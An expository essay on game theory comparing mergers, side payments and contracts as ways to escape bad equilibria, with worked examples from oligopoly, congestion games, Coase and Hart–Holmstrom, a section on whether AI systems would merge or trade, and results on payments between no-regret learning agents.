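In Cave's example, three people can share a dollar if they all agree on how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. The Nash solution gives each of them a third. If two of them merge, the dollar is split equally between the pair and the other person, so each member of the pair gets only a quarter.

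More generally, if $k$ of $n$ people merge, their combined share changes from $k/n$ to $1/(n-k+1)$, which is smaller whenever $1 < k < n$. Before the merger, each of the $k$ people could block the deal, but afterwards they share one veto. The paradox therefore depends on a rule that gives every party equal weight, however many people it represents.

Merging can strengthen players who would otherwise compete with one another. In an example from *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005), player 1 can create a payoff of 1 with either player 2 or player 3, but players 2 and 3 can create nothing without player 1. If player 2 asks for a share, player 3 can offer to work for less, and vice versa. The only division in the core, the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by itself, gives player 1 everything. If players 2 and 3 merge, player 1 can no longer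 replace one with the other, and an equal split gives the merged player half.

Knudsen and Østerdal prove that under any rule that treats all players alike and always picks a division in the core when one exists, merging benefits the members in some games and harms them in others.

### Coalitions that slow everyone down

In the Cournot example, the merging firms lose and the outsider gains. The opposite can happen in traffic. In *The effect of collusion in congestion games*, Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler (2006) found that coalitions can raise the total delay when players share roads or network links and each extra user slows down the others.

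Suppose driver A can take either of two roads, driver B has to take road 1, and drivers C and D have to take road 2. On road 1, a driver alone has a delay of 1, and two drivers have a delay of 4 each. On road 2, two drivers have a delay of 2 each, and three have a delay of 5 each.

| A's choice | A | B | C | D | A and B together | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
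| Road 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |

Acting alone, A takes road 1. If A and B merge, the merged player sends A to road 2, because this lowers the pair's total delay from 8 to 6. But it raises C and D's total delay from 4 to 10. The merged player takes into account the 3 that A adds to B's delay on road 1, but ignores the 3 that A adds to each of C's and D's delays on road 2. If all four merged, they would send A back to road 1.

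Hayrapetyan and colleagues measure this effect with the price of collusion. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (2015) defines it as the total cost in the worst equilibrium with coalitions divided by the total cost in the worst equilibrium without them. In the example, this ratio is 16/12, or about 1.33.

One might expect coalitions to be harmless if all the traffic has the same origin and destination. Huang, in *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games*, shows that they can still increase total delay, even in a network of three parallel links. In Huang's model, each player controls a sizeable amount of traffic and can divide it among routes, as a freight company might. Collusion cannot raise the total delay if two conditions hold:

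- the delay on each link rises in a straight line with traffic, and
- as total traffic grows, the best way of routing it never uses any link less than before.

If either condition fails, collusion can be harmful. When delays rise linearly, an efficient algorithm can check the second condition, so a network operator could test for it before letting users merge.

Coalitions can also leave a game without an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Ordinary congestion games always have one, but Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Equilibrium and Potential in Coalitional Congestion Games*, point out that this is typically no longer true once players form coalitions, for example when several truck drivers work for the same company. They give conditions under which such an equilibrium still exists.

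### Would everyone agree to merge?

A merger of all the players avoids these problems because it leaves no outsiders to respond or be harmed. But each player may prefer to let the others merge. If all three firms in the Cournot example merge, they earn 36, or 12 each. A firm that stayed out while the other two merged would earn 16.

Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, ask when such a threat to leave is credible. In their model, all players start in one group and try to reach an agreement. Any subgroup can leave permanently and make a binding agreement among its own members. The resulting groups then play a Nash equilibrium against one another. Before leaving, a subgroup considers whether it, or the players it leaves behind, would split up further.

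With three firms, the full merger is stable. If one firm left, the remaining two would earn 8 each by staying together and 9 each by separating, so they would separate. The firm that left would then earn 9, less than the 12 it earns in the full merger.

With five firms, the full merger fails.

| Groups | Profit of each group | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | 36 | 7.2 |
| Four together, one alone | 16 | 4 in the group, 16 alone |
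| Two pairs, one alone | 9 | 4.5 in each pair, 9 alone |
| All separate | 4 | 4 |

If one firm leaves the full merger, the other four would earn 4 each by staying together but 4.5 each as two pairs, so they split into pairs. The pairs are stable because if a firm left its partner, the other pair would earn only 2.88 per firm and would split up too, leaving every firm with 4. The firm that left the full merger can therefore expect to earn 9 instead of 7.2. The five firms then earn 27 in total, although they could have earned 36 together.

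Ray and Vohra find that the full merger holds with two, three, four or nine firms, but not with five, six, seven or eight. It fails when the remaining firms would stay in groups large enough to make leaving worthwhile.

Public goods show a similar pattern. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, each person has one unit of wealth and gets $\sqrt{y}$ from a public good that costs $y$ to provide. Only the largest group contributes. If it has $s$ members, it provides $y = s^2/4$, so each member gets $1 + s/4$ and everyone else gets $1 + s/2$.

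If three people agree to provide the good together, each gets 1.75. One of them can leave and get 2, because the other two will continue to provide it. If four people agree, each gets 2. Someone who left would get 2.5 if the other three continued, but one of those three would also leave, so the first to leave would end up with 2, the same as by staying. A group of four is therefore stable. Extending this argument to larger groups shows that full agreement is possible only if the number of people is a power of two.

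These inefficient outcomes arise even though everyone has full information and can sign binding agreements at no cost. However, the model assumes that groups can break up but never re-form. In one of its three-player games, each player gets 2.6 if all three act alone. If two stay together, they get 2.7 each and the third gets 3.7. No agreement can give all three players 3.7, so someone always wants to leave, and the other two stay together. A different agreement would make all three better off than they are after the split, and the model does not explain why they could not negotiate again and sign it. Ray and Vohra acknowledge this problem, but note that another player might then threaten to leave.

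In other models of mergers, too, the firms may not all merge. Ferrarese describes work by Kamien and Zang in which firms bid for one another simultaneously. A single owner of all the firms would earn the most, but single ownership need not be an equilibrium. In Ferrarese's own model, where merged firms become leaders, one firm in a large industry prefers to stay out of the merger even when the law allows a monopoly.

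### When no division satisfies every subgroup

A full merger can fail even if outsiders' actions do not affect what a group can earn. In 1981, Aivazian and Callen used such a case to challenge the Coase theorem, the claim that parties who can bargain without cost will reach the arrangement with the highest total payoff. Zhao (2013), in *Two Mathematical Versions of the Coase Theorem*, gives the daily profits in their example:

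| Who works together | Profit |
|---|---|
| Owner 1 alone | 3,000 |
| Owner 2 alone | 8,000 |
| Owner 3 alone | 24,000 |
| Owners 1 and 2 | 15,000 |
| Owners 1 and 3 | 31,000 |
| Owners 2 and 3 | 36,000 |
| All three | 40,000 |

The three owners earn the most, 40,000 in total, if they all merge. They would earn 39,000 if any two of them merged and 35,000 if they all stayed separate. But some pair will want to leave unless owners 1 and 2 get at least 15,000 between them, owners 1 and 3 at least 31,000, and owners 2 and 3 at least 36,000. These amounts add up to 82,000 and count each owner twice, so the three owners would need at least 41,000. This is more than the 40,000 they earn, so the core is empty.

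Bargaining could therefore go on forever, because at every stage someone can make a better offer. Suppose owners 1 and 2 leave the merger and take 4,500 and 10,500. Owner 3, now alone with 24,000, can offer 11,000 to owner 2 for a partnership and keep 25,000. Owner 1 is left with 3,000 and can offer 26,000 to owner 3 and keep 5,000. Owner 2, back to 8,000, can then offer 5,500 to owner 1 and keep 9,500.

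Zhao proposes that each owner work half the day with one partner and half with the other. If a partnership earns half its daily profit in half a day, the three pairs earn 41,000 in total. The only stable division gives the owners 5,000, 10,000 and 26,000. But this requires partnerships that can operate part-time without losing efficiency, which may be impossible if merging gives one agent permanent control. Without part-time partnerships, the owners would need a way to commit to the merger, or the merger would have to produce another 1,000.

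### Checks to run before merging

The first check is to find the equilibria of the reduced game, because the outsiders may respond to the merger. If we looked only at the merged player's best reply to the others' current strategies, we would conclude that the two merging firms gain 2.25, when in equilibrium they lose 2. The merger of players 2 and 3 in the Boolean game from the previous section passes this check, since everyone reaches their goal once player 1 has responded.

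A group can gain while one of its members loses, so each member's share needs checking too. When drivers A and B merge, B's delay falls from 4 to 1, but A's rises from 4 to 5. If one unit of delay is worth the same amount of money to both, B has to pay A between 1 and 3 units' worth for both to benefit. Even then, a member or subgroup may do better by leaving, depending on whether the rest would stay together, as in the case of the five firms.

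Finally, a merger can harm people who are not players. The buyers in the three-firm market make no strategic choices, but the number of firms that merge affects their surplus, which is the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay.

| Market | Total output | Firms' total profit | Buyers' surplus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 9 | 27 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
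| Two firms merge | 8 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| All three merge | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |

The full merger is best for the firms but costs the buyers 22.5, more than twice what the firms gain. The buyers are better off in the competitive equilibrium that the firms would like to escape. Nocke and Schutz (2025), in *An Aggregative Games Approach to Merger Analysis in Multiproduct‐Firm Oligopoly*, study firms that sell several products. They relate the harm to consumers from a merger that saves no costs to the change in the Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration equal to the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares.

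Some mergers help buyers. In the four-firm market where the merged pair becomes the leader, total output rises from 9.6 to 10 and the price falls, but the two outsiders lose.

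## Choosing between payments and mergers

Whether payments or mergers remove more bad equilibria depends on what the players value and which promises they can make. If payoffs are ordinary numbers that players can transfer, a merger removes every equilibrium that a payment for one player's move can remove, and some others. In Boolean games, where players put goals before costs, each tool removes some equilibria that the other does not.

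### Transferable payoffs favour mergers

As in the earlier blocking test, a payment within a coalition $C$ breaks a profile $a$ if transfers among the members can make a member $i$ want to switch to another action $a_i'$ and give every member a higher payoff than at $a$. A merger of $C$ breaks $a$ if the merged player can raise the sum of the members' payoffs while everyone outside $C$ keeps the same action.

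Suppose a payment breaks $a$, and let $t_j$ be what member $j$ receives on balance after $i$'s move. Then

$$u_j(a_i', a_{-i}) + t_j > u_j(a) \quad \text{for every member } j \text{ of } C.$$

Every transfer goes from one member to another, so the $t_j$ add up to zero. Adding the inequalities gives

$$\sum_{j \in C} u_j(a_i', a_{-i}) > \sum_{j \in C} u_j(a).$$

The merged player can make the same move by changing $i$'s action and keeping the other members' actions fixed. Its payoff rises, so $a$ is not an equilibrium of the reduced game. A merger of the same coalition therefore breaks every profile that a payment breaks.

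The proof holds only if the merged player gives all members equal weight. In the river example, the discharge saves the factory 2 and costs the fish farm 5. If a merged owner counted the farm's losses at a third of their value, the damage would count as about 1.67, less than the 2 saved, and the discharge would continue, although a payment would have stopped it.

The converse fails when several members have to change strategies together. In the stag hunt, the equilibrium where both hunters choose hare fails the blocking test, but a merged player would switch both hunters to stag at once.

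### How far promises can close the gap

The row player's off-path promise in the stag hunt removed the hare equilibrium without a merger, and a similar promise works for larger groups. Suppose a merged player would choose a joint action for $k$ members. The members can instead stay separate, and each can promise to pay a fine $F$ to every other member if they don't play their part of that action. The fines a member receives don't depend on that member's own action. If $(k-1)F$ is larger than the most a member could gain by deviating, playing the agreed part is dominant, so no fines are paid.

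For example, in a hunt that needs all ten hunters, a deserter who must pay a fine of 0.4 to each of the other nine loses 3.6, more than the 3 that a hare is worth. If the joint action leaves some members worse off, the others can also pay them to comply.

If players can promise to pay one another depending on how they act, they can reproduce any joint action that a merged player would take. They need enough money and a court that can observe their actions. Even then, they may prefer to offer one another less efficient contracts.

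A further difference is that the fines fix the action in advance. Suppose two hunters have each promised the other 3.5 if they themselves hunt hare, and then deer become scarce, so that a share of the stag is worth only 2:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 2, 2 | 3.5, −0.5 |
| **Hare** | −0.5, 3.5 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag is still dominant, so both hunters get 2 when they could have had 3. Their contract has turned the hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. A merged player would switch both to hare. The hunters could renegotiate. They could also have included a clause about scarce deer, but they would have needed a clause for every change that might matter.

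Fixing the action in advance can also help, because a merged player's freedom to adjust is a disadvantage when outsiders respond to it. In the four-firm Cournot market, two firms earn 11.52 together if they stay separate and 9 if they merge without becoming the market leader. If they instead sign a contract that uses large fines to bind each of them to produce 3 units, and the other firms see it before choosing their output, they earn 12 together. Where competition law allows it, such a contract can leave the pair better off than a merger, even though payoffs are transferable and the merger breaks at least as many profiles.

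### Boolean games in which only a payment works

Suppose player 1 controls $p$ and wants $p$ to be false and $q$ to be true. Player 2 controls $q$ and wants $p$ to be true. Setting a variable to false costs its owner 1, and setting it to true costs 2. As before, a bar marks a false variable. The fourth column shows the costs if player 2 promises player 1 a payment of 1.5 whenever $p$ is true.

| Profile | Who reaches their goal | Costs to players 1, 2 | Costs with the payment | Merged player's cost |
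|---|---|---|---|---|
| $pq$ | 2 | 2, 2 | 0.5, 3.5 | 4 |
| $p\bar q$ | 2 | 2, 1 | 0.5, 2.5 | 3 |
| $\bar p q$ | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| $\bar p\bar q$ | Nobody | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |

Without a payment, the only equilibrium is $\bar p\bar q$, where both players miss their goals. It is an equilibrium because neither player can reach their goal by changing only their own variable, and setting it to true costs more. At $pq$, player 1 can reach their goal by setting $p$ to false. At $p\bar q$ and $\bar p q$, the player whose variable is true misses their goal either way and can save 1 by setting it to false.

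Player 2 can break this equilibrium by paying player 1 to set $p$ to true. The payment must be more than 1 to cover player 1's extra cost, and at most 2 because payments in the Boolean model cannot exceed the recipient's cost. With a payment of 1.5, $p\bar q$ becomes the only equilibrium. Player 2 reaches its goal there, while player 1 still misses its own but has a cost of 0.5 instead of 1. The promise must apply whenever $p$ is true. If it applied only at $p\bar q$, player 2 could avoid paying by setting $q$ to true.

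A merger does not help. The merged player's joint goal requires $p$ to be both true and false, so no profile satisfies it. The player therefore minimises its cost, which is lowest at $\bar p\bar q$.

Merging can also fail when the players' goals are compatible, as an example from Harrenstein and colleagues shows. Three players control $p$, $q$ and $r$ respectively. In the equilibrium where all three variables are false, each player bears a cost of 1 and misses their goal. If player 2 set $q$ to true, player 2's cost would rise to 3 and players 1 and 3 would reach their goals, so player 3 would pay player 2 slightly more than 2 to do it. Players 2 and 3 have compatible goals, because both reach them if $p$ alone is true. But player 1 controls $p$ and keeps it false, so players 2 and 3 cannot reach their joint goal if they merge, and the merged player gains nothing from satisfying player 3's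 goal alone. No other merger removes the equilibrium either.

Harrenstein and colleagues call the two tools complementary because a merger can also remove hard equilibria, which no payment can remove. Their conclusion depends on the merged player's all-or-nothing goal. Suppose the merged player instead maximised the number of members who reach their goals and used total cost only to break ties. By Proposition 10, any move a payment can induce either adds a goal without losing one or lowers the coalition's total cost. This player would make the same move, so a merger would again remove every equilibrium that a payment can. However, it might sacrifice one member's goal to reach two others, and in a Boolean game no amount of money would persuade that member to join.

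### What it costs to use each tool

None of these results includes the cost of arranging a payment or running a merged organisation. Coase put such costs at the centre of his 1937 explanation of why firms exist. Prices can coordinate production without firms, but people have to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Coase called the costs of doing this "marketing costs", according to Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023), and economists now call them transaction costs.

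In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase applied the idea to harmful effects such as smoke and noise. The parties have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. In the river example, stopping the discharge is worth 3 to the factory and the farm together. If a contract would cost them 4 to arrange and monitor, they will leave the river dirty. But if running the two businesses as one company added only 1 to their costs, they would gain 2 by merging.

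Mergers work better than payments when a contract is hard to write, for instance because it would have to specify how much smell or what kind of noise is acceptable. They also work better over long periods, for the same reason as in the hunt with scarce deer. In Coase's account, an employee agrees to follow an employer's directions within certain limits, so the employer can decide the details later, when more is known.

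Coase suggested three reasons why one big firm does not produce everything, even if merging saves transaction costs. As a firm grows, organising each additional transaction may become more expensive, and its managers may make more mistakes in deciding where to use its resources. People may also demand more pay to give up a small business of their own, and Coase mentions reports of small shopkeepers who earned less than their assistants. A firm therefore expands until handling one more transaction itself would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

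Neither payments nor mergers suit a problem such as city smoke, which affects a vast number of people engaged in many different activities. Coase thought government regulation was most likely to help in such cases, since a government can impose rules without bargaining and has the police to enforce them. But regulators are fallible and subject to political pressure, and their general rules will sometimes apply where they make no sense. If every remedy costs more than the harm does, it is better to do nothing.

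Payments and mergers also fail in different ways when players have private information. Suppose the discharge costs the farm only 1, but the farmer says it costs 5. A merged owner who believed this would stop a discharge that saves the factory 2, for a net loss of 1. A farmer who had to pay the factory more than 2 for clean water would not exaggerate the harm. But a farmer who really loses 5 might claim to lose only 2.5 in the hope of a lower price, while the factory's owner claims to save 4 instead of 2. They could then fail to agree on a deal that would benefit both.

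### What members give up by merging

The economist Oliver Hart argued that a theory of mergers has to explain their drawbacks as well as their benefits. *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* starts from Oliver Williamson's account of lock-in. The owner of a power station can choose among many sites before building, but afterwards depends on particular partners, who can exploit that dependence. Williamson held that bringing both sides into one firm reduces the problem. Hart objected that Williamson did not explain precisely how a merger does this, and that without some offsetting drawback all transactions would take place inside firms.

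One drawback of merging is a weaker incentive to invest. Contracts leave many decisions open, and whoever owns an asset makes those decisions. *A Theory of Firm Scope* (Hart and Holmstrom, 2010) summarises the property-rights theory, in which ownership improves a party's position in later bargaining and so gives it more reason to make investments that are valuable only within the relationship. A party who gives up an asset in a merger loses some of that incentive. Under this theory, ownership should therefore go to whoever has the most important investments to make.

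Hart and Holmstrom's own model is about the loss of independence. Two units, A and B, can adopt a common technical standard only if both agree. Adoption changes each unit's profit and also lowers its manager's job satisfaction, measured in money. If the units are separate firms, each manager counts both effects on their own unit and can refuse. If they merge under an outside boss, the boss maximises their joint profit. Two numerical cases illustrate how each arrangement can go wrong:

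| | Change in profit, A and B | Change in job satisfaction, A and B | Total change | Separate firms | Merged firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 8, −2 | −1, −1 | 4 | B refuses | Adopts |
| Second case | 3, 1 | −3, −3 | −2 | B refuses | Adopts |

In the first case, the separate firms miss a gain of 4 because B would lose 3. In the second, the merged firm adopts a standard that does more harm than good. Hart and Holmstrom prove that, in their model, separate firms generally coordinate too little and merged firms too much.

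The boss has some reason to consider the managers, because they may work grudgingly if they do not get their way. Hart and Holmstrom call this shading. Suppose shading reduces the boss's payoff by half of what the managers lose. The boss still adopts the standard in both cases, but the total change falls from 4 to 3 in the first and from −2 to −5 in the second.

The proof that mergers remove more equilibria does not cover a boss who, like this one, ignores part of the members' payoffs. In the second case, if both units were already using the standard, B would abandon it as a separate firm, but the merged firm would keep it. In the first case, a payment from A to B of between 3 and 7 would solve the problem without a merger. Hart and Holmstrom rule out making such payments after the fact because each side would feel entitled to the best possible deal, and the resulting grievances would be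 harmful. They think firms rarely ask competitors for money in return for not making an aggressive move.

The main example is Cisco, whose operating system dominated computer networking in the 1990s, and StrataCom, the leading provider of a new transmission technology. The companies first tried to coordinate as separate firms, but this apparently did not work, and Cisco bought StrataCom.

A merged firm can restore some independence by letting the unit managers decide. The boss can legally take the decision back, but the managers would see that as a broken promise and shade more, so the boss will overrule them only when a lot is at stake. In the model, delegation never leads to more coordination than direct control and often leads to less, though still too much. It can be strictly the best arrangement only when the payoffs are uncertain in advance.

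### Would AI systems merge or trade?

In 2008, *trade or merge?* argued that AI systems would find merging much more attractive than companies do. Companies that trade must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, which arise because managers and employees have interests of their own. Wei Dai suggested that two AIs could avoid agency costs by building a third AI to pursue a combination of their objectives and giving it all their information and assets. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

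If so, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent. AIs that could not merge might each modify themselves to pursue the same combined objective, with a trusted third party verifying the changes. But that process might stop when only two groups were left, because there would be no third party to verify their changes.

Dai argues that the choice depends on how often the parties deal with each other and how much the merged agent costs to run. Suppose each trade has a transaction cost of 1 and a merger costs 20 to negotiate and verify. If the merged agent has no further costs, merging is cheaper after 20 trades. If it has agency costs of 0.8 per trade, merging is cheaper only after 100 trades. If those costs are 1 or more per trade, merging is never cheaper.

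Technology that makes AIs easier to verify might also make trading cheaper. Coase noted that inventions such as the telephone can lower both the cost of organising a firm and the cost of using the market, so firms may become larger or smaller. AIs that could inspect a jointly built successor might also write self-enforcing contracts. If this lowered the cost of each trade from 1 to 0.1, a merger that cost 20 would need 200 trades to pay off instead of 20, even with no agency costs.

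A more basic doubt is whether the AIs will have objectives they can combine. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a forum question, points out that AIs may not have explicit utility functions, in which case proposing to merge their utility functions is not much better than proposing to merge those of humans. It compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Running a copy of another AI to see what it does would not be easy either, because it is hard to test an AI safely in isolation.

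One reply in that discussion is that AIs which improve themselves will probably end up with a stable, explicit representation of their values, which would make them harder to manipulate and easier to cooperate with. Another is that even AIs without utility functions could negotiate over a successor's values and build it together. The closest human equivalent might be raising a child, which is slower and gives the parents far less control. Both replies are predictions about what advanced AIs will be able to do, and the second still requires the parties to verify the successor's values.

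*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) describes a case where objectives don't need to be combined. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The costs of coordinating people grow faster than their number, which limits the size of companies. But if the workers were all copies of one AGI serving the same person, they would have no conflicting values, and a company could grow much larger. Dai thought some countries might put all their productive resources under one AGI to outcompete others.

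*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* also mentions a gain from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose one monopolist supplies an input to another, neither has production costs, and the final price is 12 minus the quantity sold. If they stay separate, each adds its own profit margin.

| Arrangement | Price of the input | Quantity sold | Final price | Joint profit | Buyers' surplus |
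|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 6 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 4.5 |
| Merged | 0 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 |

The merger benefits the buyers as well as the owners, unlike the mergers of competing firms in the previous section. But a contract can achieve the same result. The supplier, which earns 18 when the firms are separate, can charge a fixed fee of between 18 and 27 and nothing per unit of the input. The case for merging therefore depends on whether the contract would be costly to write and enforce.

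Using copies may not remove every conflict. One participant in the forum discussion imagines billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working for people around the world. Another doubts that the copies would act together, because cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself is not trivial. This participant expects most of them to side with the people they work for. Dai avoids this problem by assuming that all the copies in the company serve the same person.

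*Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* adds that AIs could copy learned skills to one another like files and coordinate without contracts. A commenter wonders whether this would still hold once AIs keep learning after training, but still expects them to be much better at it than people. Sharing skills would make a merged agent more capable but would not settle which goals it should pursue, so two AIs with different goals could share everything they knew and still have to bargain.

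Merging is also harder to reverse than trading. A company can sell a division it should not have bought, and parties to a contract can let it expire. But AIs that have handed all their assets to a successor cannot take them back if they chose the wrong weights or missed a flaw in it. This is a reason to start with trades, which limit what either party can lose while they learn about each other.

### Which tool to use

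The table applies once someone has confirmed that the equilibrium is bad and that the gain from leaving it exceeds the cost of the remedy.

| Situation | Tool to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One player's move would raise the group's total payoff | Payment to that player | The payer cannot avoid the payment by changing their own action |
| Several players have to move together, and the right action is known in advance | Promises with fines for anyone who does not take part | Each player can afford the fine, and a court can observe their actions |
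| The right action changes often or is hard to describe in a contract | Merger | The merged agent counts everything its members care about |
| Players put goals before money, and their goals conflict | Payment | The player who moves does not lose a goal |
| A Boolean game is stuck in a hard equilibrium | Merger of players with compatible goals | The merged player controls the variables it needs |
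| Outsiders would respond to a merger in a harmful way | Contract that fixes the members' actions | Outsiders see the contract before they act |
| Members value their independence or need to keep investing | Payment, or a merger that leaves decisions to its units | The boss has a reason not to take the decisions back |
| The parties are unsure of each other's payoffs or reliability | Short-term payments | Either side can stop without a large loss |
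| The harm affects too many people for them to negotiate | Tax or regulation | The regulator knows enough about the costs and benefits |

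## Payments and contracts between learning agents

Software agents that bid in auctions or set prices often learn by trying actions and shifting towards those that earn more, rather than working out an equilibrium in advance. Removing a bad equilibrium helps such agents only if it changes the behaviour they end up learning. Payments can affect both that behaviour and how the agents reach it.

In the stag hunt, row's off-path promise to pay column cost row nothing, because column could read the promise and work out what row would do. If column instead learns only from its own payoffs, it discovers the promise only when row pays, so row may have to pay several times before column's behaviour changes.

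### Learners without regret

Most results on payments between learners assume that the agents have no regret in the long run. An agent's regret after $T$ rounds is the extra payoff it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, with the others' actions unchanged:

$$\max_{a_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a^t).$$

An agent is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player gets 1 less per round by cooperating than by defecting. An agent that cooperates in 100 of 1,000 rounds therefore has a regret of 100, or 0.1 per round. For this average to go to zero, the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates must also go to zero.

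In the stag hunt, the no-regret condition does not determine which outcome the agents reach. Two agents have no regret if both always hunt stag or if both always hunt hare. Which outcome they reach depends on their initial strategies and how they learn.

### Users who pay each other's agents

In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) study users who have no-regret learning agents play a game for them but choose the agents' payments themselves. In the first stage, each user $i$ chooses a payment policy, which sets the amount $p_{ij}(a)$, between 0 and a large cap $M$, that $i$'s agent pays each other agent $j$ at every profile $a$. In the second stage, the agents play the game repeatedly and learn from payoffs that include these payments, with no outside money added. The policies stay fixed long enough for learning to settle, and users care only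 about their long-run average payoff.

In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1/3. If only one player defects, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 2 if it is player 1 or 1 if it is player 2. Without payments, both agents learn to defect. Player 1 can do better by paying slightly more than 1/3 whenever player 2's agent cooperates. Player 2's agent then learns to cooperate, while player 1's agent still defects.

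| Who pays | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Player 1 | about 1.67 | about 0.33 | 2 |
| Player 2 | about 0.33 | about 0.67 | 1 |

Both arrangements with payments are approximate equilibria of the game between the users, since the payer could offer slightly less. Player 1 must also stop player 2 from buying cooperation in return, so player 1's policy pays the full cap $M$ whenever its own agent cooperates. Player 2 can refund that amount but cannot pay more. Without a cap, player 2 could refund the money and add a counteroffer, as players can in Jackson and Wilkie's model of unlimited promises.

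Payments of this kind recover part of the lost payoff. For symmetric prisoner's dilemmas in which a lone cooperator gets 0, Kolumbus and colleagues find that the users' total payoff in equilibrium is at least half the maximum. Without payments, it can be an arbitrarily small share. In asymmetric games, the better equilibrium still reaches half, but the worse one may fall far below that, because the user with less to gain may be the one paying.

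### When paying is worthwhile

Suppose learning without payments leads to an outcome $x$, and user $i$ considers paying the other agents to reach a profile $y$ instead. Let $W$ be the total payoff. For every other player $j$, let $R_j(x,y)$ be the most $j$ could earn while the others play $y$, minus what $j$ earns at $x$. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that user $i$ gains exactly when

$$W(y) - W(x) > \sum_{j \ne i} R_j(x,y),$$

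and the difference between the two sides is $i$'s long-run gain. In the public-good game from earlier, where two contributors get 2 each and a lone contributor gets −1 while the other gets 4, the condition shows what a self-interested user will buy:

| Outcome that row pays for | Rise in total payoff | $R$ for column | Row's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Only column contributes | 3 | 0 | 3 |

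$R$ is 4 in the first case because the column player could free-ride on the row player's contribution. The row player therefore pays for the outcome with the lower total, as in Jackson and Wilkie's example.

The incentives are better if $y$ is already a Nash equilibrium. The payer then spends money only while the agents are learning, so the average cost goes to zero. If two agents are stuck hunting hare, either agent's user would gain by paying for a switch to stag, since this raises that user's own payoff from 3 to 4. More generally, if no-regret learners could settle on an outcome with a lower total payoff than the best pure equilibrium, there are learners whose users would want to start paying.

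With two users, every equilibrium in payment policies leaves both at least as well off as before, because either can cancel the other's payments. With three or more, two users may agree on payments that harm a third.

### What bidders gain, sellers lose

Payments can also help agents act against an outsider, such as the seller in an auction. Suppose two agents bid in every round for the same kind of item, which is worth 10 to one user and 6 to the other. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so honest bids would give the seller 6. The high-value user can offer the rival agent a tiny payment for bidding zero and commit to a bid of 10 by promising to pay the cap after any other bid. The rival agent cannot profitably outbid 10, so it learns to bid zero.

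In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. For this auction, Kolumbus and colleagues assume mean-based learners, which rarely play an action that has clearly done worse than another in the past. If the high-value user pays $\eta$ whenever the rival bids zero, the best $\eta$ is half the rival's value, or 3 in this example.

| Auction | High-value user | Low-value user | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
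| Either kind, price of 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Second-price, with payments | almost 10 | almost 0 | 0 |
| First-price, high-value user pays 3 for a zero bid | 4.9 | 3 | about 1.2 |

The numbers in the last row add up to only 9.1 because the low-value agent wins about 22 per cent of the auctions. They come from the equilibrium distribution of bids, and 100,000 simulated auctions with a standard learning algorithm gave very similar numbers.

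The practical obstacle is that agents need a way to transfer money outside the auction. Kolumbus and colleagues point to blockchain markets, where trading bots already make payments that depend on whether their transactions get priority. A seller or regulator may object to a payment that helps the bidders escape a bad equilibrium.

### An outside payer whose payments shrink

An outside mediator can pay learners to reach a particular equilibrium without recovering the money from the game. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) ask how little such a mediator can spend. The mediator watches no-regret learners play for $T$ rounds and may pay them, but cannot charge them.

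No fixed total budget is enough. If the mediator can spend at most 1,000 in all, two agents that hunt hare forever miss out on at most 1,000 in payments. Over enough rounds, that is almost nothing per round, so the agents can ignore the mediator and still have no regret. The total budget therefore has to grow with the number of rounds, but it can grow more slowly than they do, so that the average payment goes to zero.

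The mediator pays a small bonus for the target action and compensates any agent that loses out because others have not yet switched. This makes the target action dominant. A rough calculation explains the cost. Suppose the target action is always better by at least $\alpha$. An agent that misses the target $n$ times then has a regret of at least $\alpha n$. Common algorithms have a regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, so $n$ is at most about $\sqrt{T}/\alpha$. Leaving out constants, the mediator spends

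$$\alpha T + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\alpha},$$

where the first term is the bonuses and the second is the compensation. The sum is smallest at $\alpha = T^{-1/4}$, which gives an average payment of about $2T^{-1/4}$. Over 10,000 rounds this is 0.2 per round, and over 100 million rounds it is 0.02. The average falls to a tenth, although the total rises from 2,000 to 2 million.

Zhang and colleagues prove that both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink at this rate, $T^{-1/4}$, for pure equilibria of games in which all players move once, at the same time. The stag hunt should cost the mediator even less, because a hunter already prefers the stag by 1 if the other hunts it. The mediator can therefore drop the bonus and pay only hunters who wait for the stag alone.

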